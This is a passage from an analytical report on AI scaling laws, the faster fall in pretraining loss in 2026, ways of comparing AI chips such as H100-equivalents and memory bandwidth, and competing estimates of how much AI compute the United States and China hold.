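0.34 × 0.28 / (0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

reducible loss ∝ compute^(−0.154)

Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or about 0.70. That is a cut of about 30 percent.

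For Chinchilla, the formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.25. Ten times the compute would bring it to about 0.18, a hundred times to 0.12 and a thousand times to 0.09. Each tenfold increase cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, which is why people call the returns steady. The returns also diminish, because each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by a smaller amount. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute. Returns likely diminish because a model learns common patterns such as grammar early, and what remains is rarer and more varied.

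A small fall in loss can still matter a lot to users. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes 12 percent of such tasks. At 95 percent it finishes 36 percent, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. A large fall in loss can also matter little, if it comes from better predictions of text that no user cares about. The scaling laws forecast average loss, but forecasts of particular skills have been much less reliable.

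### Loss fell faster in 2026

Until recently, outsiders had little idea whether the curves still held at the leading companies. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should compare their models by this measure and base shared safety standards on it.

OpenAI reports loss as "log-perplexity", which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct tokens was about 40 percent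 for GPT-4 and about 47 percent for the model at 0.76. These scores can't be compared with losses from the DeepMind formula, which describes different text.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All 13 were tested on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. From 2022 until early 2026, pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted.

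Standard scaling laws suggest that if compute grows by the same multiple each year, loss will fall by slightly less each year than the year before. To make loss fall seven times as fast through compute alone, a developer would have to raise its yearly growth multiple to roughly the seventh power. A company whose pretraining compute had been growing fivefold a year would need it to grow almost 80,000-fold in a year, which is impossible. A company whose compute had been growing only 1.5-fold a year would need about 17-fold growth, which it might manage once if it had plenty of chips.

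The explanation depends a lot on what OpenAI was doing before 2026. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had a large stock of chips ready to use. The record fits this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

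Anthropic's figures also suggest catching up. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

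The break could also be partly an artifact. OpenAI's test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that measurement might explain the graph's shape. Thezvi doubts this but points to another problem, which is that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. Since that happened long before February 2026, it could distort the earlier trend more than the recent one.

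OpenAI's chart shows loss by date but not the compute used to train each model. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP. Without that, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall in loss came from more chips and how much from better methods.

### Capability without lower loss

OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their loss barely changed, so most of the improvement must have come after pretraining. According to Techkoll, Kaplan wrote that large-scale RL at Anthropic also brought big gains in capability with almost no change in loss.

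The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but two indices that combine many tests of ability, Epoch AI's ECI and METR's MCI, showed no matching change in trend. In a note that had less review than METR's usual reports, METR researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, so progress in reasoning can raise test scores while loss stays flat.

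In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress comes from sources other than pretraining. He compared reasoning models that had equal pretraining loss and whose weights anyone can download. Their ECI scores still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent, which suggests that about half of the progress came from sources other than pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Some of the other half will also have come from better pretraining methods, which required no additional chips.

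This weakens any measure based on hardware alone, though compute still matters because RL, reasoning and experiments all use a great deal of it. The computing power of new chips grew steadily while OpenAI's loss went from nearly flat to falling steeply, so someone who watched only chip sales would have missed the change. How OpenAI used its chips and how good its methods were probably mattered more in those months than how many chips the world had.

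The effect of a lead in chips also depends on how the chips are used. If one country has ten times the compute of another and uses it equally well, it can run about ten times as many agents and experiments. If both put the same share of their compute into one training run, the leading country's model would have a reducible loss only about 30 percent lower under the 2022 formula. A rival whose training methods need a tenth of the compute could close that gap without more chips, but it would still have far fewer chips to run the model on.

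## How is one chip compared with another?

A raw chip count gives every chip the same weight, although some are thousands of times faster than others. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used such a count when he argued on a podcast that China already has enough compute to build frontier AI. He said China makes 60 percent of the world's "mainstream" chips, maybe more. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* objects that mainstream chips are the kind that run washing machines and car engines. By its estimate, one Nvidia B200 does as much arithmetic as 20,000 typical car chips, so a country would need two billion car chips to match 100,000 B200s. The true number is probably closer to one billion, because the article gives the B200 about twice the 8-bit speed of the newer B300, but a billion car chips would be no more useful for building frontier AI.

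Huang also had a better argument. AI calculations run in parallel, so he asked why China couldn't just put together four or ten times as many weaker chips. Answering that requires knowing how many of one chip equal one of another.

### The H100-equivalent

Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), using the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 as the unit:

H100e = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

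A chip's peak speed depends on numerical precision, so Epoch AI multiplies the speed by the number of bits. US export rules do the same and call the result total processing performance (TPP). An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 16,000. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1,000 trillion, which gives 8,000, so it counts as half an H100.

Epoch AI used this method to compare the 2026 output of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

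| Estimated 2026 output | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9-fold |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6-fold |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26-fold |

Epoch AI rounds the last figure to 25. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but less than 4 percent as much computing power, measured in H100e. The inputs are uncertain, but Huawei's share is at most 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

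The estimate also shows how a count can mislead about one company's progress. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 1.5 million chips to include about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 of the previous year's 910C. At half an H100 each, the 950s supply about 535,000 H100e. That leaves about 345,000 of the total for the 910Cs, or 0.8 each, which rates the older chip above the newer one. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's description of the 950 as Huawei's most powerful chip, but it makes physical sense. The 910C has about two-thirds more silicon, and TSMC reportedly made many of its processor dies, while the 950 relies much more on the Chinese foundry SMIC. Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, so its chip count would nearly double in 2026. If most of the 2025 chips were 910Cs, its computing power would rise by only about 40 percent.

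The H100e depends entirely on arithmetic speed, which is the first two rows of this table of rounded peak figures.

| | H100 | H20 | B300 | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 2,000 | 300 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | No 4-bit mode | No 4-bit mode | 13,500 | 2,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 288 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
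| Link to nearby chips (terabytes a second, each way) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 |

### Precision

Even when only arithmetic speed is compared, the number of H100s a B300 equals depends on how that speed is measured. At 8 bits, a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s. Multiplying its 4-bit speed by four bits gives a score of 54,000, or 3.4 H100s. If a developer can do the whole job in 4-bit numbers, the B300 is equivalent to nearly seven H100s, because the H100 has no 4-bit mode and has to do the work at its 8-bit speed.

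ChinaTalk points out that most studies compare chips at 8 bits, which understates what newer chips can do. It says developers already train newer models at 4 bits and that inference loses little from the lower precision. The value of the B300's 4-bit speed therefore depends on who owns the chip and what they run on it.

Comparing speeds at different precisions leads to worse mistakes. The Ascend 950's 4-bit speed is 2,000 trillion operations a second, the same as the H100's 8-bit speed. Someone who compared the headline figures on the specification sheets would conclude that the two chips were equal.

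### Memory bandwidth and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market and cut its arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, so 1.5 million H20s count as only about 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). But Nvidia kept the memory fast, so by memory bandwidth the same chips equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times as many.

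Bandwidth matters because a model generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight that the model uses. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them and only 0.07 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one user, so its processor is idle almost all the time. An H20 needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about half a millisecond for the arithmetic. The H20 is therefore about 20 percent faster than the H100 for a single user, even though it counts as only 0.15 H100e.

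Companies avoid most of this waste by answering many requests at once, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. In this simple model, the H20 remains faster than the H100 up to about 44 simultaneous requests. Beyond that, its slow arithmetic limits its speed, and at 300 requests the H100 is nearly seven times as fast.

Long conversations shift the comparison back toward the H20. A chip stores a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and rereads it for every new token. Users can share that reading only where their conversations overlap. The caches also take up memory, and the 70-gigabyte model leaves 26 gigabytes free on an H20 but only 10 on an H100. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that long conversations strain memory so much that operators have to move some of the data to slower storage.

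Arithmetic speed is usually the limit when a model reads a prompt, a stage called prefill, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Huawei makes one version of the Ascend 950 for prefill, the 950PR, and another for writing answers, the 950DT. The 950PR has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has 4. Both use the same processor die, so each counts as half an H100, and the same number of either chip gives the same H100e total.

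Bandwidth also changes the comparison on price. A B300 costs about $40,000, and Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT will cost about $20,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per dollar. Epoch AI found no authoritative price for the 950DT, so this tie is uncertain. At $25,000, the 950DT would provide 20 percent less bandwidth per dollar than the B300. The 950DT's bandwidth per dollar also helps only buyers who can get the chip, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of them in 2026.

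Replacing the H100e with a count of memory bandwidth would create other errors. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of the American company Groq, whose chips keep the model in memory built into the processor. These chips have no HBM, so a count of HBM bandwidth would put them at zero even though they move data at 150 terabytes a second.

### Interconnect

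The largest models don't fit on one chip, and exchanging results between chips is much slower than reading from memory. Eight B200s have a combined memory bandwidth of 64 terabytes a second, according to ChinaTalk, but the links between them carry only 14.4.

Nvidia makes a rack of 72 chips in which every chip can send 0.9 terabytes a second to the others, all at the same time. Once data leaves the rack, the speed falls to 0.1 terabytes a second. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis test using DeepSeek R1. A B200 produced 941 tokens a second in an ordinary eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, although its H100e value was the same in both.

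The gain is so large partly because many current models are "mixtures of experts". Such a model has many sections, and each token passes through only a few of them. When more chips are closely linked, each chip can hold fewer sections, so it has fewer weights to read and more memory left for users' conversations.

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. Its current system links 384 chips, and it plans to ship one with 8,192 at the end of 2026. The link speeds given for Huawei's 950 and Nvidia's B300 aren't directly comparable. Nvidia's 0.9 terabytes a second is available between any chips in the rack, while Huawei's 1 terabyte a second is the rate at which a chip can put data into a shared network, where data for a distant chip may pass through several congested links. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how severe this congestion gets, such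 as the total capacity between one half of the system and the other. Epoch AI still considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive with Nvidia.

### Software

The MI355X, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, ran one model at 192 tokens a second in February 2026 and at 3,660 in May. Wing VC attributes the 19-fold gain to three changes in an open-source program that runs models. The February figure probably reflects unfinished software more than the chip itself, but it is still the speed a buyer would have got that month. Mature software also improves. Nvidia claims, according to The Decoder, that software alone made its 72-chip B300 racks 2.7 times as fast on one test in six months.

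Huawei's software, CANN, is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. ChinaTalk ranks the 910C slightly below the H20 for training, although the 910C's rated arithmetic speed is about five times the H20's. The ranking is weak evidence because ChinaTalk cites no test for it, but Epoch AI also thinks H100e figures overstate what Huawei's chips can do.

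CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, could improve fairly quickly. Export controls push Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, and their complaints and fixes give Huawei the kind of feedback that Nvidia has had from American laboratories for years. If CANN improves, the chips Huawei has already sold will produce more useful output, but their number and their H100 equivalents (H100e) will stay the same.

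### An index for inference

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed. The index estimates how much work a chip can do on a fixed set of agentic tasks with long, growing contexts, and expresses the result in GB300-equivalents. The GB300 is the B300 paired with Nvidia's own general-purpose processor, and Nvidia sells it in the 72-chip racks.

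Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that a GB300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but about 25 times its capacity on an index of agentic inference. So 25 H100s match about ten GB300s in 8-bit speed but only about one on the index. On the same index, a B300 has about 1.9 times as much capacity in a 72-chip rack as in an eight-chip server.

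These ratios come from a model of how chips behave, so tests on real machines are a useful check. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, reports one called AA-AgentPerf, which replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. The GB300 served 57.5 agents per chip, about 41 times as many as the 1.4 served by the H200, which is an H100 with more and faster memory. NVIDIA says the gap per megawatt of electricity was up to 20-fold, and gives much of the credit to the 72-chip rack. The test supports the view that arithmetic speed greatly understates the GB300's advantage. But the exact ratio depends heavily on the speed targets, because a system that barely meets them can serve very few agents.

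Any measure of inference capacity depends on how the operator runs the system, since handling more requests at once raises total output but slows the response to each user. Nexithon Technologies describes a November test of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens a second in total and 161 for each user. With 1,536 requests, the total rose to 48,929, but each user got only 32 and typically waited up to nine seconds for the first token. Both totals are valid measures of the system's capacity, though they differ 61-fold.

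Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combined the index with data on chip sales. In the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Most of the difference comes from newer chips. Suppose a company owns 100 H100s and buys 64 GB300s. Its computing power rises from 100 H100e to 260, also 2.6-fold, but its capacity for agentic inference rises from 100 to 1,700, or 17-fold. The world's capacity rose much less because many chips in use at the start of the year were already fairly new and not every chip sold since was as good as a GB300. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

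The index lowers the value of older chips, so it would tend to favor countries that bought recently. It doesn't apply to training. A simple chatbot with short conversations would probably gain less from a GB300 than an agent would.

### Two countries with equal totals

ChinaTalk tests the H100e with a thought experiment about two imaginary countries, Nvidiana and Huaweiopolis, which have 2 million H100e each.

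| | Nvidiana | Huaweiopolis |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier chips | 300,000 | 50,000 |
| Middle tier | 600,000 (H100s and H800s) | 450,000 (older Nvidia chips and Huawei's 910B) |
| Older or weaker chips | 650,000 | 6.5 million (H20s and others) |
| All chips | 1.55 million | 7 million |

It concludes that Nvidiana can train and serve the next generation of frontier models but Huaweiopolis can't, and that more chips wouldn't close the gap.

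The article doesn't give the H100e value of each tier, but Nvidiana's total is easy to reproduce. If its frontier chips are worth 3.9 H100e each, the average for Nvidia's 2026 output, they supply about 1.2 million H100e. The middle tier adds 600,000. To reach the total, the older chips would have to average about 0.35 H100e each, roughly the value of Nvidia's A100 from 2020.

Huaweiopolis's total of 2 million H100e is harder to reach. Its frontier chips supply about 200,000 and its middle tier at most 450,000, so the other 6.5 million chips have to provide the remaining 1.35 million, or 0.21 each. An H20 is worth only 0.15, so if all 6.5 million were H20s, the country would have about 1.6 million H100e. It reaches 2 million only if many of its weakest chips are considerably faster than an H20.

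ChinaTalk's conclusion about training is mostly right. A large training run needs tens of thousands of well-connected chips, and Huaweiopolis has few good ones, scattered over several sites. But "can't" is too strong, because if 100,000 of its middle-tier chips were H800s in one place, they could complete a run about a quarter to half the size of Grok 4's in 90 days. Slow links mostly make training take longer, because in the usual method every chip waits for the others before it starts the next step. This waiting keeps updates from arriving out of step, which ChinaTalk warns can stop a model from learning at all.

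The argument about inference is weaker. ChinaTalk says that much of Huaweiopolis's arithmetic capacity would go unused because memory could not supply data fast enough. That is true of chips with fast arithmetic and slow memory, but the H20 has slow arithmetic and fast memory. If the 6.5 million weaker chips were all H20s, their combined memory bandwidth would be 26 million terabytes a second. Nvidiana's entire stock would have between 6 and 10 million, depending on how many of its frontier chips are Rubins. For a model that fits in a single server, Huaweiopolis could well serve more users than Nvidiana, though it would need far more buildings and electricity. ChinaTalk leaves cost out of the comparison.

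Running agents favors Nvidiana. If its 300,000 frontier chips were GB300s in racks, the index would value them at 7.5 million H100s, and its other chips would bring the total to about 8.3 million. Huaweiopolis's capacity depends almost entirely on how its H20s are valued. It would have about a third of Nvidiana's capacity if each H20 counted as 0.15 H100s, based on arithmetic speed, but slightly more than Nvidiana if each counted as 1.2, based on memory bandwidth. The H20's value also matters for training, because Huaweiopolis could use its H20s to generate the attempts that reinforcement learning needs.

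## How many chips does each country have?

Analysts have to estimate how many AI chips each country has. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had estimated China's share at just over 5 percent, while ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put it at about an eighth.

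These figures for China differ partly because they count different sets of chips. The 10 percent figure covers chips inside China. The 5 percent figure covers chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled ones. The one-eighth figure includes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The estimates also use different methods, which miss different things.

### Sales figures

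Estimates of the world total start with the accounts of the companies that sell the chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes how Epoch AI makes these estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. AMD, for example, said that its AI chips brought in over $5 billion in 2024. Its main AI chip that year, the MI300X, sold for $10,000 to $15,000. If $5 billion had come from the MI300X alone, AMD would have sold between 330,000 and 500,000 of them. The full model also allows for several types of chip and for changes from quarter to quarter.

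Nvidia's total is more certain because the company has said that it shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025. Epoch AI checks its model against that statement.

Epoch AI relies on outside analysts for its Huawei figures, and their estimates differ. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's 2025 output was 152,000 of its 910B chips and 653,000 of the faster 910C. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total is 13 percent lower in chips but about 30 percent lower in computing power (roughly 390,000 H100e against 550,000). The US Commerce Department put Huawei's output at 200,000 chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely in China.

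Epoch AI's estimate of the world total has risen quickly. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported just over 15 million H100e. By April, Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025 was about 20 million. Much of the increase probably came from adding another quarter of sales, because the Nvidia revenue data in the earlier version ended in October.

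Nvidia records revenue when it delivers a chip to a customer, often a server maker, so a chip counted as sold may not be running in a data center until weeks or months later.

Sales figures don't show where chips went, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' own capital spending. This works well for companies that publish a lot. For CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, the estimated chip stock implies 2025 revenue of $4.93 billion, close to the actual $5.1 billion.

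Chip counts are hard to estimate for most countries. Epoch AI can't divide about a quarter of the compute from Nvidia chips among individual owners. Those owners probably include most of the buyers in Nvidia's "sovereign AI" category, which brought in 15 percent of its data center revenue in 2025. Nvidia says the customers in that category are mainly in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK, but it doesn't say how many chips each country got.

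### Customs records

Customs records show which countries import chips. They are useful for AI chips because companies package nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*), so almost every chip bound for another country crosses Taiwan's border first. Epoch AI combines customs data with estimates of domestic production, which matter mostly for China.

By this method, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the compute. The average AI chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. The American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, so the US lead was still growing.

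Trade data have their own errors. The product codes in one widely used trade database cover processors, memory and computers of every kind, and World Trade Atlas warns that they can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. Trade values also reflect price and quantity, so to count the chips, an analyst has to estimate how much of a shipment's value came from AI chips and then what each chip cost.

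Two countries can also record the same trade differently. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. An analyst who used only the Malaysian records would credit Malaysia with about $3 billion of servers that were probably in China.

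### Known clusters and satellite images

A third method is to list the clusters that companies and governments have announced or that reporters have found. In Epoch AI's survey of such clusters, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance as of May 2025, and China had 15 percent. But the survey covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who use the data, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The survey still gives China a larger share than the customs data do, so it probably missed a lot of American capacity too. China's share may also have fallen since May 2025.

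Satellite images help estimate chip counts at the largest sites. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), Epoch AI was tracking more than 60 large data centers in July 2026, which together had about 12 million H100e, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. Only three of the top 60 were in China. The remaining nearly three-quarters of the world's compute was in smaller or unidentified sites.

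Those figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the end-2025 total would have reached only about 32 million by mid-2026. Some of the 60 sites were still under construction, and if the 12 million includes their unfinished buildings, 44 million is too high.

Researchers can also estimate a company's whole stock from a few visible sites. For Amazon, You and colleagues start with two data centers in Indiana and Mississippi that hold about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They judge, mainly from Amazon's cloud revenue and other companies' research, that this is about half of the total, which gives 2.5 million. If the two sites held 40 percent instead, the total would be 3.25 million.

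### Planned data centers counted as real ones

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a widely repeated ranking by TRG Datacenters, gives the UAE 23 million H100e and puts China behind India. It used 746 clusters from Epoch AI's survey. Its totals can't be counts of installed chips, because the top ten countries add up to about 79 million H100e, five times the world total that Epoch AI published in January 2026. Those chips would also need about 35 gigawatts of power, while Epoch AI estimated that all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10.

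The UAE's figures are inconsistent. TRG says the country has over 188,000 AI chips, but each would have to be as fast as 123 H100s to supply 23.1 million H100e.

This is because TRG included planned sites. Epoch AI's survey labels these sites as planned, and they account for nearly all of the largest totals.

| Country | TRG's total (million H100e) | Planned sites in Epoch AI's survey (million H100e) |
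|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 | At least 36.6 |
| UAE | 23.1 | At least 22.5 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | At least 7.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| France | 2.4 | About 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 | At least 1.1 |

South Korea's total of 5.1 million comes from a single data center planned for 2028. Half of the American total comes from a possible Meta campus that Epoch AI labels a rumor and rates as unlikely.

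Most of the UAE's total comes from a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030, which Epoch AI lists at 20 million H100e. TRG apparently counted part of the campus twice by adding another 2.5 million for Stargate UAE, an OpenAI project within it. Without these two entries, the UAE has about 0.6 million H100e, some of which may also be planned. Epoch AI gives no chip count for either project, which is why TRG could report so much compute and so few chips.

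The 20 million figure is weak even as a forecast. Epoch AI calls it a very rough estimate based on the campus's stated power and completion date. It works out to 4,000 H100e per megawatt, more than four times as many as OpenAI's Stargate data center in Texas had in March 2026.

TRG's raw chip counts have the same problem. They put France second in the world with 989,000 AI chips, but about 920,000 of those are in planned sites. China ranks seventh by computing power, with 400,000 H100e, partly because outsiders know little about its plans. Federal Reserve staff used the same data but avoided this mistake by charting planned clusters separately and leaving China out of that chart.

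### ChinaTalk's total for China

ChinaTalk tried to add up all the compute that Chinese companies can use, wherever it is.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100e) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
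| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

Legal imports are the most certain part of China's total, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their revenue. Chinese customers legally bought nearly 2 million chips. About 1.5 million were H20s, which add only 224,000 H100 equivalents, and 116,000 were H800s, which add another 116,000.

Huawei supplies most of the domestic compute, with 1.25 million chips totaling about 701,000 H100e. Nine other Chinese companies, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, have made almost as many chips, about 1.2 million, but those add only 204,000 H100e.

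The smuggling figure combines CNAS's estimate of 140,000 for 2024 with ChinaTalk's estimate of 312,000 for 2025. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate by 30 percent, from 240,000, after news broke of an alleged scheme at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is higher, at 660,000 H100e, but well within ChinaTalk's range.

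Remote access is the largest and least certain part of the estimate. ChinaTalk started with reported projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle and the Chinese company ByteDance, then multiplied the total to account for undiscovered projects. It asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely.

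If ChinaTalk's ranges for the four parts are right, its range for the total is probably too wide. ChinaTalk added the four low estimates to get the low end and the four high estimates to get the high end, so the true total would reach 4.8 million only if all four parts were at the top of their ranges. If the errors in the four estimates are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.3 to 3.9 million. However, the ranges for the parts are partly guesswork, and ChinaTalk is confident in its total only to within an order of magnitude. It also doesn't subtract chips that have burned out.

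### Working backwards from demand

The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China's AI models need. Nick Corvino made this estimate without seeing the supply-side one and also reached about 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino first estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses keep the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running around the clock. Since he thought only about 55 percent of deployed inference chips are busy at any moment, he concluded that China needs about 431,000. Training takes another 298 million H100e-hours a year, and he assumed that a training chip does 2,336 hours of useful work in that time:

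237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 558,000

This is his minimum. He then assumed that only 20 percent of China's whole stock is in use, because other chips are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

Many of the inputs are guesses. Corvino put Chinese businesses' use of AI models at about 40 percent of the American level. He based his training estimate on the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, then added 50 percent because he suspects Chinese laboratories understate their compute. The 20 percent figure affects the result most. Raising it to 30 percent lowers the result to 1.9 million, and cutting it to 10 percent raises the result to 5.6 million.

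The last step also seems to count idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20 percent as the share of China's chips in use at a given moment, but his 558,000 already includes idle ones. The training hours, spread over a year, would keep about 34,000 H100e busy. Adding the 237,000 for inference gives 271,000 busy chips, and dividing that by 20 percent gives a total of about 1.4 million, half his figure. The agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is therefore weak evidence for either. ChinaTalk later gave its result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, a much narrower range than the evidence supports.

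One of ChinaTalk's readers raised a different objection. The Chinese government says that the country processes 140 trillion tokens a day, and the reader calculated that this would take 7.3 million H100e. That is correct if each H100 processes 0.8 million tokens an hour, the rate Corvino used for business customers in the US. But Corvino also estimated that 300 million casual users, at 1,000 tokens a day each, need only about 1,000 H100e, which implies about 12.5 million tokens an hour per H100. At that rate, about 470,000 H100e could process the 140 trillion tokens. A token count is a poor guide to the number of chips without details of the models and how companies run them.

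### The Chinese government's figure

Another reader pointed ChinaTalk to a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second, at the end of 2025. The reader's comment doesn't give the numerical precision of those operations, which is needed to convert the figure into a number of chips.

| Assumed precision | H100 speed (trillion operations a second) | China's total |
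|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2,000 | 0.8 million H100e |
| 16-bit | 1,000 | 1.6 million H100e |
| 32-bit | About 500 | 3.2 million H100e |

The 16-bit reading best fits ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million chips inside China, which excludes remote access to chips elsewhere. The 8-bit reading looks too low, because legal imports and Huawei's chips alone come to almost 1.2 million. The 32-bit reading would require nearly twice as many chips as ChinaTalk estimates. But the 16-bit fit could be a coincidence, since the government may not know about smuggled chips and may define AI compute differently.

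Official figures are more useful for measuring growth. Xinhua reported 2,592 EFLOPS for the end of September 2026, which is 63 percent more than the end-2025 figure, or about 1.9-fold growth a year. The world's AI compute grew about 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If the two Chinese figures use the same definition, China's share of the world total was falling.

### Location, owner and user

ChinaTalk's numbers make it possible to reconcile the different estimates of China's share. This table adds one kind of compute at a time and divides the running total by 20 million H100e, the world total for the end of 2025.

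| Compute included | Running total (H100e) | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus other Chinese companies' chips | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
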